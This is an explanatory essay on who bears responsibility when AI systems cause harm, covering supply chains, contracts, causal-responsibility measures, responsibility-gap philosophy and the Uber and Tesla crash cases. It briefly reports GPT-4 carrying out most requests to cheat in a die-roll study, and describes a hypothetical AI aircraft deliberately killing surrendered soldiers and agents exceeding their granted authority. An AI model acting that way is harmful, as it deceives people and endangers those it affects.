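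The engineers have a point about control, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot anticipate every use, and the range of uses narrows as the software gets closer to a customer. Passing responsibility down the chain would be acceptable if the last person accepted it, but Widder and Nafus found that people near the end passed it on too. In the hiring example, the model firm's engineers expect the software company to handle bias in hiring, the software company's engineers expect the recruiter to use her judgment, and the recruiter assumes that the engineers have made sure the ranking is sound.

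Interviews with 27 people, some of whom the researchers found through their own contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the findings fit those of earlier interviews. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that developers were committed to preventing harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users. Widder and Nafus also found exceptions. A potential client asked one team to track the actions of garment workers, under the name "object tracking". An engineer who watched the videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away, and never had to tell the client why. This outcome depended on someone who minded happening to look at the data.

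Following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, Widder and Nafus recommend that engineers take responsibility for their own working relationships. They do not want every engineer to foresee every misuse. An engineer at the software company would need to ask the model firm what its tests had found, and ask the employer how many CVs its recruiters would read, but would not need to understand the whole supply chain.

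### Contracts that move the loss

Lawyers also divide up responsibility in writing. In a recent example from banking, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside AI agent into its systems because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) connects his statement to products such as Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September. Muse users can link their financial accounts through another company, Plaid, and get advice on their balances and investments. The bank said that it blocks agents that try to log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing through such intermediaries when the customer has authorised it.

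If an agent gets through and loses money, customers who gave it their credentials bear the loss, the bank warned on the same day, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* go further, making anyone who uses an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for its errors, including when it misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". The bank also provides its website "as is" and disclaims liability for many problems, though it adds that this does not reduce its legal obligations to clients.

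The bank has a reasonable case, because it did not build the agent, cannot see the customer's instructions, and may be unable to tell the customer from software that has the customer's password. But the customer cannot see how the agent works either. The developer is best placed to stop the agent from exceeding its authority, but a contract between the bank and its customer places no duty on the developer. The customer would have to pursue the developer separately, and might find a similar disclaimer in the developer's terms.

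The bank's clause identifies exactly who is responsible, which avoids the confusion that usually comes with many hands. But it places responsibility on the party that knows the least about the software and has the least money to absorb a mistake. An alternative is to limit what an agent can do. Hong describes how Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but requires them to approve each trade and does not let the assistants make payments or withdraw money.

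The contracts behind the hiring tool could work similarly. The model firm's terms require customers to check that the model suits their purpose. The software company's contract describes the ranking as advice and leaves hiring decisions to the employer. Under the employer's internal policy, recruiters must use their own judgment. On paper, each firm has made someone responsible, but the responsibility falls to a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 300 applications.

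The applicant signed none of these documents. The documents can determine which firm reimburses which, but they cannot by themselves cancel any claim she has against a firm she has no contract with. They may still discourage her from pursuing a claim, because every firm she writes to can send her a page that appears to make someone else responsible.

### How much responsibility does each party have?

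The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern showed in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) that an additional contributor only sometimes leaves less responsibility for everyone else, though people often talk as though responsibility were a fixed quantity. They measure causal responsibility, meaning how close an actor's conduct came to making the difference between harm and no harm. If the conduct was a cause of the outcome, the actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that conduct made the difference. If the conduct was not a cause, the degree is zero.

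Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. One voter's choice would be decisive only if five others switched sides first, making it 6 to 5, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six who voted for the winner could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Now suppose the applicant was rejected because of three faults, any one of which would have kept her out of the top 20. The model marks down her writing style, the scoring scheme penalises a career break, and the employer has set a filter that excludes her postcode. Correcting the model would have helped her only if the scoring scheme and the filter had also been corrected, so *k* is 2 and the model firm's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same reasoning gives the software company and the employer 1/3 each.

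Suppose instead that there was one fault and three chances to catch it. The model firm could have warned its customers, the software company could have tested the tool on sample CVs, and the recruiter could have read some low-ranked applications. None of them did. Any one of these steps would have got the applicant her interview, even if the other two parties had changed nothing. So *k* is 0 for each party, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

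| Case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One voter in an 11–0 result | 5 | 1/6 |
| One voter on the winning side of a 6–5 result | 0 | 1 |
| One of three faults, each enough to cause the harm | 2 | 1/3 |
| One of three failed safeguards, each enough to prevent the harm | 0 | 1 |

The three degrees of responsibility in the safeguards case add up to 3, so they cannot be shares of a single whole. Involving more people does not always reduce each person's responsibility. When several people each neglect a check that would have prevented the harm, each of them is as responsible as if they had been the only one. "The others missed it too" is a particularly poor defence here, because if any of the others had done their check, this person's neglect would not have led to the harm.

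The measure has limits. When three firms each commit a fault that would have been sufficient on its own, each firm scores lower than a lone offender would, although it behaved no better. The measure also counts causes whether or not they were wrong, so the applicant herself gets a degree of 1, because she would not have been rejected if she had not applied. Blame also depends on what people owed each other and what they knew.

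Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge by defining a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations the actor thought possible before acting. Suppose the recruiter saw a 2% chance that the tool had buried a strong candidate whom she would find by reading further. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 if she was wrong to stop reading, so her degree of blame is 0.02. If the software company's own trials had led it to expect such errors in 30% of vacancies, and a fix would have prevented them, its degree of blame is 0.30. Both had a degree of responsibility of 1 for what actually happened. A company could lower its degree of blame by running no trials, so a fair forum would often want to judge it by what it ought to have known.

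All of this assumes that someone can establish what would have happened otherwise. With a vote, they can do this by counting the votes, but with a hiring tool they need old versions of the software and the co-operation of the firms that hold them.

### What delegation does to the person who delegates

Responsibility can also weaken when a single person hands a task to a machine. The behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

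The main task was a standard test of honesty. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned more money, so they could profit by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. Of those who used a machine, one group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a 1. Another group chose from honest and dishonest datasets to train the machine. A third group only set a goal, by moving a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

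About 95% of the participants who reported for themselves were honest, compared with roughly 75% of those who wrote rules, about half of those who chose training data, and only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal. Participants who wrote rules had to spell out a lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6", while those who set a goal could produce the same lie without stating it, by turning a dial towards profit.

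The comparison is somewhat uneven, because anyone who moved the dial even slightly away from full accuracy counted as less than honest, and some may have seen this as a compromise rather than cheating. The differences are too large for that to fully explain them. The stakes were small and cheating took money only from a research budget, so the results are not a sound basis for predicting fraud at work.

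Köbis and colleagues also let participants write instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In one study, however, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42%, even though obeying would have earned them money. Adding warnings to the model's instructions reduced its compliance. Explicitly banning the particular form of cheating worked best, but some cheating usually remained. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often.

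Delegating to a machine therefore weakens two protections. Vague instructions spare people the discomfort of asking for something wrong, and a machine is less likely than an employee to object. An employer who would never tell a recruiter to avoid applicants with young children might tell a tool to find people who will "hit the ground running" and stay late. If the tool then marks down applicants with career breaks, the employer can sincerely say that nobody asked for that. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the employer may have a degree of responsibility of 1 without feeling responsible.

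### Is accountability sometimes unattainable?

Nguyen and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Kassel, argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no actor can fill the role of the one who answers, so no effort within the arrangement will produce accountability. Most writers instead treat the problems described above as obstacles that better standards, records and laws could remove.

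The researchers searched a database for academic papers that combined AI or algorithms with words beginning "unaccountab", and selected 15 papers from the 472 results and some further references. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 concerned with AI's social side. They listed 20 conditions that undermine accountability, each with a question for investigators to ask. Some are versions of the problem of many hands, including a new one in which AI agents create further agents faster than anyone can trace them. Others concern time, as when the developers who understood a system leave and the model keeps changing. Another condition occurs when an organisation names a responsible person who has no authority to intervene.

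The conditions also reinforce one another. For instance, long supply chains make a system harder to understand and give each firm someone else to blame. One engineer in the interviews compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and could imagine AI developers saying they were just using someone else's component.

The evidence for the list of conditions is stronger than the evidence that accountability is "unattainable". A search for papers about unaccountability will naturally find writers who think accountability is failing. One researcher coded all the interviews, although the whole team reviewed the codes. The counts measure how many passages mention a condition, not how often it occurs in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they detected 17 of the 20 conditions, but they concede they chose an extreme case.

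They also concede that much of this could be fixed in theory, and they place the conditions on a scale. At one end, a company can largely fix the spread of responsibility among its own staff by allocating duties clearly and tracking who does what. Most conditions lie in the middle, where new rules or incentives could work but the firms that benefit from the present arrangement resist them. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because the supposed bearer of responsibility there is a machine that cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even then, a government can make a human pay or forbid the use. The phrase "regardless of effort" therefore covers only the efforts of people who leave the present arrangement as it is.

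Others argue that tracing harm through a supply chain is hard but feasible. Cooper and colleagues call it "an addressable technical challenge" and recommend audits at every stage of development instead of a single one at the end. They note that researchers came to expect developers to look for and correct unfair discrimination by algorithms, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends that policymakers allocate responsibilities along the chain, taking into account how each system is released and what its makers disclose. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user mainly responsible but give suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Hopkins and colleagues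 consider it decisive that people design AI supply chains and could design them differently.

These proposals would fix most of the problems in the hiring example. The firms could keep the versions they used, the model firm could be required to pass on what its testers found, the software company could be required to test the whole tool, and the employer could appoint someone with the authority to reopen a rejection. All of this is technically possible, but it costs money, and each firm is safer from complaints if the others know less, so firms are unlikely to do it all voluntarily.

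Rules also have to reach the people they are meant for. Nguyen and colleagues found 20 interview passages about practitioners who were unaware of existing accountability standards or had no contact with them. None of the 15 academic papers they studied mentioned this problem. Another standard would not help those practitioners unless someone told them about it and checked whether they followed it.

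The claim that accountability is unattainable is therefore too strong for ordinary supply chains, where the companies can be identified and the obstacles are mostly cost and reluctance. It is more convincing when nobody can identify the operator and the machine is the only visible actor. The opposing view is also too strong if it means that records and rules are enough to find someone to blame. A complete set of records might show exactly how the applicant came to be ranked 140th and also that no one did anything wrong. The model firm might have disclosed what it knew, the software company might have tested the tool properly, and the employer and the recruiter might have had no reason to doubt it.

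## Can an AI system do harm for which no human is to blame?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe what happens when machines learn for themselves.

### Machines that learn in use

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and an owner who uses the machine as described takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. The manual can be unwritten for familiar objects. Everyone knows what candles do, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible, though the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias also describes a case in which nobody is responsible. He imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

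His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines keep learning in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that their makers did not choose and cannot fully check.
3. The makers and operators of these machines therefore cannot predict or control some of what the machines do.
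4. When one of those actions does harm, it is unjust to hold the makers or operators responsible for it.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be harms for which nobody is responsible.

The second premise is the new one. A programmer can find and correct any error in a conventional program written line by line, but someone who trains a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, can only test it from outside. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn where passengers are waiting. The lifts have to experiment, which may strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it cannot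 say who will have to wait.

In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer or the parents are responsible, and suggests that perhaps neither is.

The argument fits some current systems less well than it fits the lifts. The internal numbers of many language models stay fixed after release, so the firm can test the same version that its customers will use. But it can't test every situation in which they will use it, so a weaker form of the third premise still holds. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion sound broader than it is, because it may still be right for somebody to pay compensation for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it.

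### Sparrow's war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. Suppose an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or mistook its target. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial for the AI's attack.

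The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it anyway. A weapon that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

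Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, as they do with long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells may land off target, and is responsible for the resulting deaths. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more an autonomous weapon's own choices determine who dies, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

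The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would give others cause for remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If one could, it would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would still mean a person's death.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not really control them, but who cannot bear the blame themselves. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, since the enemy and their families are owed at least that, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides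 a way to work out who is responsible.

Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomous" means. He concedes that if it means only that nobody can reliably predict what the weapon will do, the comparison with artillery may be close enough for the officer to remain responsible. He finds a responsibility gap only when the machine chooses in some stronger sense, and he admits that the nature of this ability "must remain somewhat mysterious". Today's AI agents can find ways to a goal that nobody suggested, so they come closer to his case than the missiles of 2007 did. But this might only make it more reckless to launch one, and the officer would then deserve more blame.

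### Four gaps

"Responsibility" covers several things in these arguments. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame. An automated car crashes, for example, in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to those they deal with. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
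- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the workings of its software secret.
- **Active responsibility:** before any harm occurs, the people who build or use a system do not recognise a duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern.

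Only the first gap is about blame, and the gaps can occur separately. In the hiring example, the recruiter could not explain the ranking even if the software company had plainly been careless. In another case, engineers might fully explain a crash after months of work and find that nobody could have foreseen it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies produce them too.

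### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, identified a further gap. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. In the experiments he reviews, people punished those who broke a group's norms even when they lost out by doing so, and they cared more about what an offender deserved than about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher thinks ordinary carelessness is not enough to justify retribution. Even where there is some fault, a large team may share it, and each member's part may be tiny compared with a harm as serious as a death.

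A strict believer in retribution could object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped it, so nothing is missing. Danaher accepts this. His gap is a mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He worries that it might lead the public to pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. Manufacturers could also exploit it by designing robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. In studies he cites, people held a robot more responsible when it looked more human and explained less of what it was doing.

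One proposal would hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are held responsible for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A rule this strict fills the retribution gap by punishing people who may not deserve it.

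### Blame for releasing the machine

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts responses to the responsibility gap into those that deny it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that accept it and worry. Many of those who deny the gap start their argument from the decision to release the machine.

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, despite the vehicle's autonomy. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is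 autonomous. He thinks they have not done so.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believe that responsibility gaps exist, but they agree that a car company's manager can be to blame for the result of releasing a vehicle while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that there are any gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

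Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, though there may have been no safer system to sell instead. Danaher thinks it unfair to call every release of an autonomous machine reckless, because society does not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. Both points are reasonable, but they protect only makers who had good grounds for the release and took proper care. The original reply still eliminates most of the gaps a company might want to claim.

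Another reply, which Danaher (2022), *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, attributes to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is that when a machine is in use, it and a person are often acting together, with the person in charge. People can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even without controlling every movement. Nyholm thinks the same holds for machines, and other writers make a similar comparison with trained animals.

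This identifies whom to question, but does less to show that they deserve blame. If an employee unexpectedly assaults a customer, the manager is to blame only for something the manager did wrong, such as ignoring earlier complaints. The assault itself is the employee's fault. When a machine replaces the employee, no one is left to bear that part of the blame.

### Is AI different from a bridge?

Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, say that society accepts this and should accept the same for AI. In their view, makers have to reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and make failures as rare as is technologically feasible. If makers do all this and an accident still happens, nobody is to blame and nobody has been wronged.

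Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI, which is the difficult question. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but it is harder to set standards for a system whose behaviour emerges from many firms' contributions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also don't want engineers alone to decide when a failure rate is low enough. Courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but they have become less willing to do so, partly because a profession's opinion can reflect its own interests. The objection is a good reason to set public standards for AI, but it doesn't show that accidents would still leave a troubling gap in responsibility once those standards existed.

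Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that technology creates a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, either someone can trace the harm to a responsible human, in which case there is no gap, or no person or machine is suitable to blame, in which case demanding someone to blame is misplaced. This argument is rather hard on victims. Parents who ask who is to blame for their child's injury have asked a reasonable question, even if the answer is "nobody", and they may need an investigation to find that out.

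Part of the dispute is about words. Königs argues that even if responsibility gaps exist, they need not concern us much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. Königs had partly anticipated this objection, saying that if "gap" has to mean a problematic absence of responsibility, he would deny that gaps exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that the debate largely repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give to feelings such as resentment, in which case better engineering will not resolve it.

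### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener finds too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver is morally answerable because he caused the death and because driving carries a duty to guard against such accidents. The driver owes the parents an explanation, even if it is only that he took every care and still failed.

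If an AI system drives the lorry, many people may be in the driver's position. Software engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users may all have contributed to an accident they had a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks the difficulty is dealing with it in practice. Each person can escape blame by showing that they took care, but they still have to answer for the accident.

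Kiener defines responsibility as answerability and says he does not mean blame. His argument therefore does not close the culpability gap, though answerability is still valuable to the victim. It may also bring back the problem of many hands, because a family with twelve people to question could be referred by each of them to someone else.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance, agreeing to answer for whatever a machine did in return for a prestigious office, even with no other connection to its actions. Kiener (2022) also asked whether people can close responsibility gaps at will by taking responsibility. Such an agreement makes the burden fairer and tells victims who will answer for the harm. But volunteering to take the blame for an unforeseeable harm does not make someone guilty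 of wrongdoing, and if the officer knows this, the victims will too.

### Might some gaps be welcome?

By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are worth having, because some choices are tragic. In a tragic choice, a person has two duties, can't fulfil both, and will leave something wrong whichever they choose. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one faces such a choice. She can persuade herself that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or pass it to someone else, who then carries the burden. If she passes it to a machine, nobody has to carry the burden, as long as people don't insist on blaming a human afterwards.

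Danaher claims this only for some cases. A hospital that uses such a machine still chose to use it and probably approved the rule it follows, so the hospital can be to blame if the rule is bad. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants cheated far more when they could leave the details to a machine, which is another reason for caution. The argument is most persuasive where a careful doctor would have been blameless whichever patient she saved, because the machine would then spare her guilt without letting anyone avoid deserved blame.

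### One broken arm, three versions

Matthias's example of a robot pet can serve as a test. In each version below, one company makes the robot, the robot learns to gallop on its own in a family's flat, and a three-year-old ends up with a broken arm.

In the first version, the company's testers had seen the robot gallop into toddler-sized dummies, and managers sold it before Christmas without fixing it or warning buyers. In the second, the company knew the robot would invent new movements and that some might be dangerous. The company limited the motors' speed, tested the robot for thousands of hours in furnished rooms and warned parents about collisions. But this flat has a long polished floor, and the robot learned to take a run-up and slide, which made it move faster than its motors alone could drive it. In the third version, the robot trots past without touching the child. The rhythm of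 its feet sets off a kind of seizure that no doctor has described, and she falls.

The main arguments imply different verdicts:

| Argument | Known defect | Unforeseen slide | Unknown seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No gap, because the company hid a danger | Gap | Nobody responsible |
| Danaher (2016) | No gap if managers were reckless | Gap, even if the company was slightly careless | Gap if people still want a culprit |
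| Königs | No gap | No gap if anyone was careless; otherwise possible | No gap, because autonomy is not what removes the blame |
| Kiener | Managers answerable and to blame | Company's staff answerable | Answerable if their duty covers any injury |

In the first version, the managers are clearly to blame, even though the robot learned to gallop by itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could still find a gap in active responsibility if the staff had thought protecting toddlers was somebody else's job.

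In the third case, nobody is to blame for the seizure, but the reason is a lack of medical knowledge. A clockwork toy with the same rhythm would have caused the same seizure, and few people would say that the toy had created a responsibility gap.

The disagreement over the second version is about how precisely someone has to foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Everyone foresaw that the robot might hit a child, even if nobody foresaw it sliding along a polished floor. Ordinary blame does not require much precision. A man who throws bricks off a roof need not know whom he will hit. The company therefore can't excuse itself just by pointing out that this manoeuvre was new. Since 2004, no maker of learning machines has been able to claim it didn't know that such machines can behave unexpectedly.

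Foreseeing a kind of harm is still not enough for blame, because every car maker foresees crashes. The company must also have taken an unreasonable risk, and whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what it was for. Letting a toy experiment freely around toddlers is hard to justify when the benefit is a longer battery life. The risk is easier to justify in Matthias's example of software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The software may give some healthy people a frightening diagnosis, but without it some patients with cancer might get no diagnosis. If its makers tested it well and disclosed its limits, an unexpected error could be nobody's fault.

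An AI system can do harm for which no human is to blame, and its ability to learn can be part of the reason. But the range of such cases is narrower than Matthias suggested. They require a justified release, serious precautions and a failure that those precautions could not reasonably have caught. The excuse also does not last long. Once the company hears about the polished floor, it is to blame if another child's arm is broken the same way.

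### Paying is a separate question

A legislature could make the company pay for the broken arm in all three versions by adopting strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Danaher thinks such rules or public insurance funds could fill most gaps in compensation, so he considers the retribution gap the harder problem. Making the robot a legal person, as Leibo and colleagues propose for some agents without owners, would also add a source of money but no one who deserved blame.

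Königs separates the two questions in morality as well as in law, since a person can have a moral duty to compensate someone without deserving blame. In the third version, it may be fair for the company to pay because it profits from the robot and can spread the cost over all its customers, but that doesn't mean its engineers are to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on compensation alone. A rich company may treat payments as a business expense, and liability for harm does not cover a careless release that happens to hurt nobody. The child's parents could also object that they would receive the same payment whether the managers had hidden a known danger or done everything right, so they could not learn from it which had happened.

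## Who has been held to account after past failures?

Courts and inquiries have had to decide who was to blame for a harm and who should pay for it. Two car crashes in the United States and two benefits scandals, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, are among the best documented cases, and their outcomes differed greatly.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo made the car, and Uber fitted it with an experimental driving system and chose to test it on public roads. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

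The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then at various moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to consider jaywalking pedestrians, WNYC reported in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent, but it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber did not let the system use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. Yet the system was not designed to alert the operator,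 according to the investigators' early findings, quoted by Connecticut Public (2018). Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She had told investigators that she was monitoring the system's screen and had not used either of her phones. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and gave her distraction as the probable cause.

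It also listed contributing causes at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and it rarely checked its video of the operators. Arizona had no process for approving the safety of such tests in advance. Herzberg had drugs in her blood and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

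The NTSB could only make recommendations, not hold anyone to account for any of this. Federal rules keep it from assigning fault, and a statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, said she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the local office had a conflict of interest. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No Uber manager faced charges. The company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks of her death for an undisclosed sum. It shut its Arizona self-driving operation two months after the crash, as METRO Magazine reported, and sold the whole self-driving business in 2020.

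### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was in the position of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who had grown used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

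The Tempe case fits Elish's term imperfectly. Vasquez was the lowest-ranking person involved and the only one convicted, but the term covers operators with limited control, and she had a steering wheel, a brake and, according to the NTSB, probably enough time to react. Watching television while supervising an experimental car is careless by any ordinary standard. Her lawyers maintained that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at a work device, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed this claim.

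Vasquez did not control the design of the job. Uber decided that one person would do it alone, on repeated loops of the same route, with software that would neither brake hard nor warn her. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber could have found out that its operators were struggling with it. Several safeguards failed together, and on Chockler and Halpern's measure, a second failed safeguard does not reduce anyone's responsibility for the first. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally responsible, so the case supports part of Elish's argument.

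Prosecutors had a reason, unrelated to protecting technology, to charge the safety driver and not Uber. They could prove what she was looking at, second by second. To convict Uber, they would have had to show that a series of management decisions, each fairly ordinary by itself, amounted to a crime.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between the parties. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

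Tesla had built and sold Autopilot, but McGee had chosen to use it and was supposed to be watching. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla argued that McGee's negligence caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

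In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

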